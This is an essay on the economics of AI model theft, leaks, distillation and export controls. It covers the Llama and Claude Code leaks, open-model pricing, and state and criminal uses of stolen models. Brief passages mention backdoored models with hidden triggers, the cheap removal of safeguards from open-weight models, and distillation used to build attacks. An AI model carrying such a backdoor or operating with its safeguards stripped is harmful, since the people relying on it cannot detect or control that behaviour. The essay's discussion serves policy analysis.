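A competent team can learn what to try from a single sentence, but not most of what it needs to know to make it work. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train transformers at larger scale with an older training procedure if they processed more than 128 examples at a time. Researchers had long thought this procedure was simply worse than its replacement, until others found settings that made it almost as good. Someone who learned only the name of the procedure could easily have concluded that it did not work.

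Stolen code would usually include the settings, so it is more useful than a stolen memo. The code is less likely to show why the developer chose those settings or how to change them for a larger model or different chips. Experienced engineers can work this out faster because they have seen many training runs fail.

A company can therefore get what the files omit by hiring the developer's staff, which is legal if they do not bring secrets with them. They know which ideas failed and how their old team diagnosed its problems. CXMT seems to have relied on their knowledge when it recruited Samsung's engineers, although prosecutors say it also had the engineers' notes.

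Salaries are not a large obstacle for a company that can afford the compute. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year. Two hundred people at that salary would cost $70 million a year, less than 1% of the $9 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on R&D compute in 2025. Senior researchers cost far more, but persuading good people to come is the harder problem. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn about half as much as their counterparts at the two American companies, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

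A hired engineer's knowledge of a former employer's secrets goes out of date, much as a stolen model does. The engineer's skill lasts longer and helps to produce new methods, so a team is a continuing source of them, unlike a stolen file.

The leading Chinese developers probably don't lack engineers. Toner calls their scientists genuinely innovative, and Lambert thinks the developers' access to talent is broadly similar to that of Western companies. But for a criminal group or a company new to AI, engineers may be as hard to get as chips.

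### Can the stolen model do the engineering?

Engineers may not stay this important, because AI models now do much of this work themselves. According to the American agencies, MiniMax has used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and improve its internal software. MiniMax has also claimed that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. A thief could use a stolen model in the same way to adapt the code, run experiments and help train its successor, so the stolen model would itself produce the later improvements.

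The best recent evidence on how far this can go is from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI research would keep accelerating with no increase in human researchers or compute. In their basic model, this happens if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

- *a* is the percentage rise in the pace of improvement when existing methods become 1% more efficient. It is usually well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find.
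- *b* is the percentage rise in that pace when AI models become 1% more capable.
- *c* is the percentage rise in the models' capability when methods become 1% more efficient.

In an invented example where *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, the total is 0.8. AI then speeds up research, but growth slows unless somebody adds more people or compute. If *b* rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate by itself.

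Cunningham and colleagues compare this condition with data, using Epoch AI's index of capability. They estimate that for AI research to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to make that research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure has been around 9% since programming agents appeared, so the condition was not yet met in September 2026. The figure has been rising, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. They describe this as a rough calculation based on engineers' reports about their own work.

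The 9% figure also gives a rough idea of what a thief would gain. Mozilla reports that the best open-weight model was five points behind the best closed one on the same index on 1 September 2026, and that the average gap is eight. If each point adds 9% to research productivity, replacing a free model with a stolen one would make a thief's research about 1.5 times as productive with a five-point gap and twice as productive with an eight-point gap. This large gain would last only until the free models caught up with the stolen one.

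The calculation assumes that the thief has everything else its research needs. Cunningham and colleagues list several things that could hold research back even if models were very capable, including human judgement about what to study, good data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers. A stolen model could replace some of the judgement and generate some of the data, but it cannot supply compute, and every copy that works as an engineer uses chips that the thief could have used for training or for serving customers.

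So a stolen model can make up for a shortage of engineers, and more so as models improve. But the developer can use the same model, or a newer one it has not released, and usually has more chips to run it on. Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap between companies with a lot of compute and those with little, even if the difference in compute doesn't change. As engineering skill becomes available to anyone who can run a good model, more of the profit should go to whoever owns the chips.

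## What leaked and open models show about customers and distribution

A company with chips and a model still needs paying customers to make money. The best evidence on how much customers matter comes from cases where a model became freely available. If many companies have the same model and only some earn money from it, the difference must come from something else they own.

Anyone can use a leaked or open model, while a thief may hold the only copy outside the developer's own computers. Companies that all have the same public model compete away most of the profit from it. A thief who keeps the copy secret competes only with the developer and sellers of similar models, and so could earn more. But the thief cannot lawfully sell the stolen model, whereas companies can usually sell an open one.

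### The Llama leak of 2023

In April 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, published a language model called OPT. It released unusually full documentation, including the logbooks its engineers kept during training, but withheld the weights of the 175-billion-weight version. A year later it took a similar approach with a more advanced model, Llama, which people had to apply to use. Azoulay and colleagues recount that the weights appeared on the message board 4chan on 3 March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking applications. They were shared as a torrent, which people download from one another's computers, so Meta had no practical way to get them back.

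Universities and start-ups built on Llama almost at once. Stanford researchers trained it to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. Researchers at four universities produced Vicuna, and a Berkeley group used dialogues from the internet to make Koala. Within a month, compressed versions could run on people's own devices. By Azoulay and colleagues' count, 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced by the end of 2023 were based on Llama, Alpaca or Vicuna.

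The speed of this work alarmed at least some people at Google. An internal memo that leaked in May 2023 warned that outside developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.

Closed products kept gaining customers even after the leak. OpenAI's ChatGPT reportedly had more than 100 million monthly users in January 2023, before the leak, and 100 million weekly users by November. By then, more than 2 million developers were also using OpenAI's models in their own software.

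This is weaker evidence for the value of distribution than it seems, because the free models were also worse. Azoulay and colleagues warn against taking claims of equal quality at face value, citing a test on questions for kidney specialists in which open models did far worse than the closed GPT-4 and Claude 2. Many customers may have stayed with ChatGPT because it gave better answers. The case is also out of date, since the best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones.

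### The Claude Code leak of 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has two main parts. One is the Claude model, which runs on computers that Anthropic controls. The other is the harness, a program that customers install. It gives the model instructions for using other software and limits what the model may do.

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published the harness's source code by mistake. According to VentureBeat (2026), an update on a public software registry included a file meant for internal debugging. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) says the file pointed to an archive of the complete code. Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026) reports that the leak did not include the model's weights and, according to Anthropic, exposed no sensitive customer data or passwords.

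Competitors could now study how the harness worked. They could also see some of Anthropic's plans, because the code contained dozens of apparently finished features that Anthropic had not yet released.

Copies spread across the code-sharing website GitHub within hours. Anthropic sent about 8,100 takedown requests under American copyright law but soon narrowed them to just under a hundred, according to heise's *Claude Code Leak*. Meanwhile, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had reportedly used OpenAI's programming agent to rewrite the core of the harness in another programming language. The project, Claw Code, became the fastest-growing in GitHub's history. Its creators say it contains none of Anthropic's files. It is unclear whether copyright covers an AI's rewrite of code that was mostly written by AI.

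Claw Code is free, but its project page, *Claw Code*, says users need a paid connection to a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or another seller. Someone who switched from Claude Code to Claw Code might therefore still have been paying Anthropic. The harness was easy to copy, but it needed a good model to be useful, and the companies that sold the models kept the income from them.

There is no sign that Anthropic lost customers overall. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was reportedly $19 billion in March. Willison (2026) gives $30 billion for April, and Anthropic says the figure passed $47 billion in May. The number of customers spending at least $1 million a year rose from just over 500 in February (Anthropic, 2026) to more than 1,000 in April (The Deep Dive, *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Surpasses $30 Billion as Enterprise Demand Accelerates*).

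These figures cover all of Anthropic's products, so a loss of Claude Code customers might not show up in them. The Deep Dive's April article puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at more than $2.5 billion, but Anthropic had already given that figure in February, so it does not show what happened after the leak. Anthropic also released a better model in April. The leak may therefore have slowed Anthropic's growth slightly without anyone being able to tell.

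Nolan reports that an earlier leak, in February 2025, exposed the source code of an early version of Claude Code three months before general release. Claude Code's revenue still reached $2.5 billion a year within a year of that leak, although competitors would have learned much less from the early version than from a later one.

The 2026 leak may have helped anyone who steals a model's weights. A thief who wants to sell a programming agent needs a harness as well as a model, and after March 2026 there was a good free one to start from.

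### Who profits from open-weight models

Hosts are companies that run open-weight models and sell access to them. Most public evidence about hosts comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of open and closed models.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 companies running models for OpenRouter's customers in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Most of the newcomers served open models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 hosts selling DeepSeek's V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5.

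Hosts of an open model all have the same weights, but competition has not brought them to a single price. Demirer and colleagues found that prices varied widely. In the most extreme cases the standard deviation of the prices was 1.7 times their average, which is possible only if at least one host charges many times as much as most of the others. Sellers of the same closed model, by contrast, charge almost exactly the same, because the developer normally sets the price.

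Speed is part of the explanation. About 14% of the hosts' offers ran more than five times as fast as the slowest host for the same model, and faster hosts tended to charge more. Speed depends on good hardware and on engineers who know how to use it. A host can therefore earn something from these complementary assets, even though it earns nothing from having the weights.

The hosts' prices are public but their costs mostly are not, so we can only infer their profit margins. Nagle and Yue treat the price of an open model as a guide to what it costs to run, which implies that margins are thin. But Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price for a model by 1% increases its sales of that model by only slightly over 1% in the short run. If customers regarded the hosts as interchangeable, far more of them would move to the cheaper one. The estimate is preliminary, because demand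 also affects prices, but it suggests that some hosts can charge more than their costs.

Even so, the amounts are small. Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens in Nagle and Yue's data, so a host that sold a trillion tokens a month at that price would take in $230,000, before paying for chips, electricity and staff. Competition passes most of the benefit of free weights on to customers, unless chips are scarce. Then more of it goes to the chips' owners, as in the bargaining game.

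The developer of an open model may earn very little from it. In one week of September 2025, OpenRouter's customers spent about $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's, which was the most they spent on any open-model developer's models. Much of the $76,000 presumably went to other companies that hosted DeepSeek's models.

Free models can also reduce the income of whoever owns the distribution. OpenRouter adds a 5.5% fee when customers buy credits. The fee brings in about 10 cents per million tokens at the average closed-model price of $1.86, but only about 1 cent at the average open-model price. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* points out that OpenRouter earns less per token as its customers move to cheaper models, although they also buy more tokens.

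### Why customers pay more for closed models

Nagle and Yue's main finding is that customers strongly preferred closed models, even though they were only slightly better and much more expensive. The table gives averages for OpenRouter, mostly from May to September 2025.

| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 79% | 21% |
| Share of revenue | 96% | 4% |
| Price per million tokens | $1.86 | $0.23 |
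| Score on GPQA science questions (closed models = 100) | 100 | 90 |

The remaining difference in quality was also temporary. In the first half of 2024, open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's GPQA score. A year later they took 13 weeks. Among models with similar prices and test scores, the open ones were still used 63% to 88% less than the closed ones.

In some cases the closed model cost more and scored lower on tests. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and 52% on a programming test, while OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 scored 67% and 46%. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

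Nagle and Yue calculate that customers across the market could have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025, roughly 70% of what they spent, by switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on the tests. This figure is much less reliable than the table because it scales up from a marketplace with about 1% or less of total sales and assumes the tests measure everything customers care about. If GPT-4.1 was more dependable at work the tests leave out, its customers got some value for the extra money they spent.

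Nagle and Yue suggest several reasons why customers pay extra, but cannot tell how much each one matters. Most of these reasons involve complementary assets that a thief would lack.

A manager who chooses a well-known brand such as OpenAI or Google is unlikely to be blamed if the project fails, much as the old saying held that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. The customer can also hold a well-known company legally responsible, which may not be possible with a small host. A seller of stolen models would be even less reassuring, since it might have to hide where its model came from.

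**Trust with private data.** Businesses send models their contracts, customer records and program code. Privacy depends on who runs the model, so a company that runs open weights on its own computers does not have to send its data to anyone. Nagle and Yue have met organisations that believe using an open model will expose their data to competitors, or that a Chinese model is unsafe even on a local machine because foreign agents might intercept the questions. Nagle and Yue consider these beliefs mistaken.

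*America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, raises the better-founded concern that a model could contain a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that begins only when the model receives a particular trigger. Nobody can rule this out by inspecting or testing the weights. Sequoia does not accuse any Chinese developer of this, but it considers the risk unacceptable in defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. A stolen model would be even harder to trust, because the thief could have altered it.

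Customers spend months adjusting their instructions to suit one model and connecting it to their other software, and they would have to repeat much of this work to switch models. In data from Microsoft's cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that at least half of companies used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their work to a single model. When Anthropic released a new model, it mostly took customers from Anthropic's older models.

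Customers who have not yet built anything around a model leave easily. The investor Tunguz (2025) reports that most models on OpenRouter lose 60% to 70% of their users within the first month. Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, but still kept only 40% to 50%. Many of these people were probably trying the models out, and OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy.

**Default placement.** The owner of a browser or messaging app can make its preferred model the default and improve the answers with information other sellers lack, such as the user's location or browsing history. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with smartphones. Google's Android has a nominally open licence, but few new companies have successfully entered the market for phone operating systems.

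**Legal access to markets.** Selling a stolen model would be risky wherever courts protect the developer, as using stolen software was for Sinovel. Websites might also remove the model's files, as GitHub did with copies of Claude Code. The thief's best customers would be in countries where the developer does not sell or cannot enforce its rights. The developer's brand and existing contracts would be much less of an obstacle there.

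Governments can also cut off access to lawful open models. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If they did, Western companies could keep using the versions they had already downloaded but would have to look elsewhere for better ones.

### Cheap models gain customers

The strongest evidence that these advantages can erode comes from OpenRouter in 2026. Demirer and colleagues report that open models' share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as customers started using a cheap closed programming model from xAI. The August peak is doubtful, because they say elsewhere in the paper that the share stayed below 30%, and Nagle and Yue say the same. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi wrote that the share was still around 30% in early 2026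 and argued that customers must care about something besides price and test scores.

The share of open-weight models then rose sharply, and by June 2026 Tunguz put it at 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classified as open or closed. Sacra reports that Chinese open models alone account for more than half of all use on OpenRouter. Some of this success may come from distillation, but customers were evidently willing to buy from less familiar developers.

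Open models' share of tokens overstates their share of revenue. At average 2025 prices, open models with 69.1% of the tokens would have about 22% of the revenue, still more than five times the 4% that Nagle and Yue found a year earlier.

OpenRouter's customers are also likely to be the least loyal, because they can switch models by changing a setting, while a large company with a direct contract has to negotiate a new one. Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly during the same months, so open models were probably taking much of the new demand for cheap work without shrinking the closed developers' business.

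The kind of work matters too. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers used some of the most capable models for programming and much weaker ones for translation. They paid an average of $0.17 per million tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimisation, which is writing web pages to rank higher in search results. A thief with one of the best models would gain little from selling translations, since a free model is good enough. The thief would do better selling to programmers, but many of them have already built their work around another company's product.

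### Why developers give models away

If hosts and customers get most of the benefit, it is not obvious why a company would spend heavily on a model and then publish it. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They think developers make up the difference later by learning from what others do with the model and improving the next one.

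They estimate the later benefit indirectly. They assume that developers choose the most profitable degree of openness, then work out how large the future gains must be to justify the choices developers actually make. A company that published its models for prestige, or to hurt a competitor, would appear in the results to expect large future gains.

A developer can also lose the position it gains by releasing a model openly. Llama was the most prominent base for other people's models in 2023. According to figures that Sequoia cites, Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

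*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study how open a developer should be. In it, an established developer competes with a newcomer for a business customer, which adapts one of their AI models for its own users. The more the customer uses the established developer's model, the cheaper it becomes to adapt that model again later. Openness also makes adaptation cheaper, but some of the benefit goes to the newcomer.

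Suppose a customer's experience with an established model cuts the cost of adapting it from $10 million to $6 million in the second year, while adapting a newcomer's model would cost $8 million. If both developers charge the same fee, the customer stays. If publishing more about the established model would lower the newcomer's figure to $5 million, the customer would leave, so the established developer has a reason to be less open. But if a low fee in the first year led to enough use to cut the second-year cost of adapting the established model to $3 million, its developer could publish everything and still keep the customer.

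Under some conditions, the developer's best degree of openness first falls and then rises as experience becomes more important. When experience matters little, the developer chooses full openness and a high fee. When it matters somewhat, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. When it matters a great deal, the developer charges a low fee, which builds enough use to make greater openness safe. Xu and colleagues add that a law requiring full openness could backfire, because the developer might abandon the low fee.

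These results depend on how much of the customer's experience with one model carries over to a competing one. All of it would carry over to an exact stolen copy, which responds to the same instructions in the same way. If the thief also copied the way other software connects to the model, a customer could switch without redoing any of the work of adapting to the original. Integration therefore protects a developer much better against open or distilled models than against a thief with the weights, though the thief would still have to persuade the customer to trust it with private data.

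## When the thief does not need a profit

A thief with an exact copy of a model may struggle to win customers, but some thieves do not want customers. An intelligence service, a government that hopes to weaken a foreign company, or a criminal planning an attack can gain from a stolen model without selling anything. Teece's framework explains who profits from an innovation, so it needs some changes to cover these thieves.

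### Which assets still matter

The table sorts the assets by the thief's aim. The sorting is a judgment, because Teece considered only firms that want a profit.

| Aim | Still needed | No longer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a product | Chips for every customer, engineers, distribution, legal access to a market | Training compute and data for the stolen version |
| Strengthening a state's military or intelligence services | Chips for the state's own use, engineers, its own data, staff who can act on the results | Customers, brand, legal access to foreign markets |
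| Lowering a rival's returns | Other companies that will run the copy on their chips | The thief's own chips, customers and brand |
| Causing harm | A little compute, skill, knowledge of the target | Customers, brand, safeguards |

The earlier formula for the profit from theft still works for a state if *p* is the value of a unit to the state instead of its price. In the invented example, a thief who could make only 20 units lost 70. A security service that also makes 20 units, but values each at 20 instead of 10, gains 14 per unit after a running cost of 6, or 280 in all. Completing the stolen knowledge costs 100 and the expected penalty is 50, which leaves 130. A state may therefore still steal when a shortage of chips would make the theft unprofitable for a seller.

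The gain also depends on what the service could have used instead. If a free model were worth 18 per unit and cost as much to run and adapt as the stolen one, the theft would add only 2 per unit, or 40 in all, which is less than the expected penalty of 50. But a foreign court can do little to an intelligence service, so the real penalty may be close to zero.

### Military and intelligence use

Most of the public evidence concerns China, and much of it involves models that anyone can download. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites research that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. If DeepSeek distilled American models, as the September 2026 advisory alleges, the Chinese military can benefit from the copying without doing any itself.

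Some researchers with military links have also distilled American models directly. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews dozens of Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026. In one, members of a military unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models to summarise program code. They found no significant difference in the accuracy or completeness of the summaries. Other researchers built a stand-in for a closed model and used it to develop attacks. A stolen copy would serve this purpose better than a stand-in, and would stay useful as long as anyone relied on the original, even after free models had become just as capable.

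Distillation also reduces the need for compute. Engineers at a state-owned electronics company distilled large models into ones small enough to run on the processors inside street cameras, where they can identify faces in a crowd. Most of the surveillance research that Cheung found used Chinese models as teachers, though one team distilled Claude to make a tool it proposed for monitoring social media.

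These papers are evidence of research, but they don't show that any system is in service. They may also understate what the Chinese military can do, because publication takes a year or two and the most sensitive work stays secret. Cheung calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models in the opening summary, but describes its role as "not decisive" in the conclusion. The second judgment fits the evidence better, since Cheung reports no test that compares a military system with and without distilled data.

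A military that steals a model still needs assets that no American developer could supply, such as recordings from its own sensors and officers who know when to trust the model. A stolen model might help an intelligence service sort intercepted messages, but the service also needs a way to intercept them.

### Causing harm

An attacker needs less than a military does. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools to help with cyberattacks. An attacker would prefer a model without safeguards. In a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China say that someone with an open-weight model can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of compute.

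Attackers can also use free models, so a stolen model helps them most in the months before a free one matches it. The committees cite an American developer's finding in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) had hacking ability comparable to that of Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview, an American model, had seemed too dangerous for general release.

Five months is not much protection, but defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws in their software. A theft on the day a developer finished its model would take that time away.

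### Giving a copy away

A thief who publishes a stolen model earns nothing from it but can still hurt the innovator. Suppose the innovator charges $5 per million tokens and spends $2 to run the model. Once the copy is free, other companies can also run it for $2, and competition keeps their price close to that. The most the innovator can then charge is

highest price = price of the free copy from a host + extra value of the innovator's own assets

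If customers will pay $1 extra for the innovator's brand, support and privacy, the innovator can charge $3, and its margin falls from $3 to $1. Customers gain the $2 it loses. If the innovator also has a newer model that is worth another $2 to them, it can still charge $5 without losing any margin.

Free release therefore does the most damage when the copy is nearly as good as the innovator's latest model and customers have little other reason to stay. It does less damage when chips are scarce. If high chip rents forced hosts to charge $4, the innovator could keep its price at $5 with an advantage of only $1.

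The legal risk of using stolen weights also gives the innovator some protection. A distilled model is more effective against the innovator, because existing law mostly does not treat distillation as theft. The House committees found that American companies already widely use Chinese open-weight models.

Prices suggest how much the innovator's own assets can be worth. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, compares Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in January 2026. The two models had the same score on a combined index of tests, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. By the formula, customers who chose GPT-5.2 must have thought it worth at least $3.61 more per million tokens, although some of that may have been for abilities the tests missed.

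Just Security argues that Chinese developers who publish what they have distilled are in effect providing a "large-scale subsidy of the global AI market at U.S. developers' expense". That effect may not be the motive, but the House committees call open release a deliberate state strategy. They point out that China's State Council ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds support developers with heavy losses.

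Luong leaves open whether China chose this approach or adopted it because it was short of chips, and gives a commercial reason for the low prices: Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software. The committees' own evidence also suggests that the developers eventually want profits, since new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These terms fit a company that gives its models away to attract users and charge them later. A company that only wanted to hurt its rivals would have no reason to add them.

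Releasing a stolen model for free also hurts every other seller of similar models, including those in the thief's own country. A government may accept this if its factories and armed forces gain more from cheap models than its AI companies lose.

### Teece's argument about countries

Teece applied the framework to countries as well as firms. If a technology is easy to copy and needs specialised factories, most of the profit will go to whoever can manufacture it cheaply, who may be in another country. The American company RCA was the main developer of colour television, but American manufacturers did not capture most of the profit. Teece gave as one reason that RCA and its American licensees were not competitive at manufacturing. He concluded that the United States could not rely on designing products while companies in Japan, Korea, Taiwan or Mexico made them.

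An innovating company's shareholders may do well even when its home country does not. If the company owns a factory abroad, it keeps the profit, but the jobs are in the other country.

A government can also take a larger share of the profit by closing access to the country's assets or market. If it bans a foreign innovator from owning factories in the country or exporting to it, the innovator can earn money there only by licensing its technology to local firms. The government can then stop those firms from bidding against each other. In the bargaining game, one knower facing two rival factory owners got all 100. If a government makes the two owners bargain as one, any split becomes possible.

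The size of the shift depends on what the country offers. A country whose only advantage is its customers can claim a share of the profit on sales to them. If it is also the cheapest place in the world to make the product, it can claim a share of the profit on sales everywhere.

China's treatment of foreign chipmaking equipment is a recent example. Beijing reportedly approves new chip factories only if at least half of their new equipment is Chinese (van Gerven, 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). Foreign toolmakers lose sales, and their Chinese competitors gain customers who might not otherwise have chosen them.

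Luong thinks China's factories could also help it gain from AI. Companies can use cheap open models in manufacturing and robotics, and the resulting data can improve later models. American chip controls do not stop China from collecting this data. Luong presents this outcome as a possibility, but Teece would expect it if models are easy to copy and the country with the best factories did not invent the models.

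### Guarding the knowledge

A government that wants to stop others from profiting from its country's technology can guard the knowledge through computer security, prosecution and limits on who may use a model. It can also withhold the complementary assets, chiefly chips and the machines that make them.

The best reason to guard the knowledge is that some thieves need few other assets. Export controls might prevent a stolen model from serving a hundred million customers, but they won't stop a group that needs only ten chips for an attack. Guarding also has to succeed almost every time, because a thief who copies a model's weights once can then make any number of copies, whereas a chip smuggler has only the chips that get across the border.

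Developers have trouble guarding their models' answers because they sell those answers. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts that were distilling its models, new ones replaced them within hours. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that had helped distillers extract the model's reasoning. Stricter checks on customers would also help, but would drive away some honest ones.

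*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the American think tank IAPS, recommends common minimum defences set by a government standards agency. The leading developers already warn each other about distillers. But smaller companies that resell access to the models often lack the expertise to detect distillers, so one shut out by the developer can go to a reseller.

IAPS also suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. If the president finds that a foreign company has knowingly engaged in or benefited from serious trade secret theft, the Act requires at least five of twelve listed sanctions. The government first used the Act in February 2026. IAPS acknowledges that treating a model's combined answers as a trade secret would be a new interpretation of the law. The bill against distillation that a House committee approved in April would avoid this problem. In mid-November,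 *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. It also exempts technology that is already public. Foreigners could therefore still distil a Chinese model by asking it questions, and the models that Chinese developers have already given away would stay free. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

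### Withholding the assets

Withholding assets can still work after a theft, as it did when Jinhua lost its suppliers. It also makes distillation harder, since distilling at scale takes substantial compute, according to IAPS. Even partial withholding helps, because each chip the thief doesn't get reduces what it can do.

In July 2026, Anthropic urged the American government to tighten its export controls, arguing that distillation was helping Chinese companies catch up quickly, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Anthropic would benefit from weaker competitors, so its support is not independent evidence that the controls work.

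Just Security proposes withholding assets as a punishment for taking knowledge, in three stages:

- The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List and refuse export licences for them by default.
- The president would use emergency economic powers to stop American cloud companies from selling them compute for training. The order would also allow sanctions on individual engineers and on the services that run false accounts.
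- If the distillation continued, the government would freeze the three companies out of the American financial system and threaten foreign cloud companies that served them with the same treatment.

At each stage, the government would tell the companies what they had to do to end the sanctions. This is sensible, because a company that expects sanctions whatever it does has no reason to stop. According to Zhou, as of October 2026 the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation.

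Zhipu's record is a reason for caution about the first stage. It has been on the Entity List since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. By September 2026, it had released what an American government agency identified as the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities so far. Zhipu might have done better without the restrictions, but they did not stop it. Just Security admits that listed companies can rent compute abroad or set up new subsidiaries within weeks.

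China can also withhold assets. It has already restricted exports of critical minerals, and the United States has little capacity to refine heavy rare earths, metals needed to make many advanced products. Sanctions could therefore cost American manufacturers more than distillation costs American AI companies.

### Do controls make China build its own machines?

The main objection to withholding an asset is that it gives the target a reason to build its own. Chinese chipmakers used to prefer foreign machines because they were better. American Affairs, a policy journal, argues that without American controls the chipmakers would have remained reluctant to rely on Chinese ones. The Chinese government had been subsidising local toolmakers since 2014, but its money could not give them demanding customers to learn from, and the controls helped to bring them those customers.

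The figures broadly fit this account. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Chinese toolmakers had 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Analysts cited in TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026) put the share lower, at 20% to 30%, up from about 10% three years earlier.

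Chinese toolmakers can gain market share without catching up. Suppose chip factories buy 25 Chinese machines and 75 foreign ones, and new controls then block 29 of the foreign ones. The Chinese share rises from 25% to 35%, although Chinese toolmakers have built no additional machines.

Shares of the world market are less prone to this problem, and they rose too, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Between 2019 and 2024 the Chinese share of the market for deposition tools, which coat silicon wafers with thin layers of material, grew from 2% to 7%. In etching and cleaning tools it grew from under 3% to almost 9%. In polishing tools it rose from 1.5% to almost 11% between 2022 and 2023, just after the main American controls began. The timing suggests that the controls helped Chinese toolmakers, though subsidies and the growth of China's chip industry must also have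 contributed.

China gained almost nothing in lithography over the same period. This matters most because lithography is the bottleneck. Even a factory with excellent Chinese etching tools needs a lithography machine to print the patterns.

In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, said that a state-owned company in Shanghai had started making immersion lithography machines, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The company reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A month earlier, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a group of forecasters had expected China to reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s.

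The forecast may still be right, because 25 machines are not commercial scale. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that about 350 advanced foreign machines are in use, so the 25 planned over two years would replace about 7% of them if the Chinese machines were as good, which they are not yet. An analyst quoted in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) said the challenge now is to make the machines reliably and get enough working chips from them. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, considers it unlikely that China will make the most advanced chips entirely on its own equipment before 2030.

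CSIS thinks any advantage from the controls may be temporary, but it accepts that they limited China's most advanced chip production and slowed its use of large AI models. It also mentions that Chinese chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022. That is poor evidence of the controls' effect, since the main ones came only that October.

The objection is right about the direction of the effect, but the effect is slow where it matters most. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends on which years matter. Suppose the controls deny China the machines from 2022 until it can make its own in 2032, and that without controls China would have kept buying foreign machines and not made its own until 2042. The controls then deny China the machines for ten years, but remove the option of denying them for the next ten. This is a good trade for someone who expects AI to change the balance of power before 2032, and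 a bad one for someone who thinks a later crisis is more likely.

American legislators seem to favour acting early. The MATCH Act would ban all sales of immersion lithography machines to China. A House committee approved it by 36 votes to 8 in April 2026, and by late November it was part of the Senate's defence bill, in a version that would also ban servicing the machines already in China. A servicing ban would affect existing factories as well as new ones, so it would hurt China sooner than a sales ban alone. It would also give Chinese chipmakers their strongest reason yet to accept worse Chinese machines.

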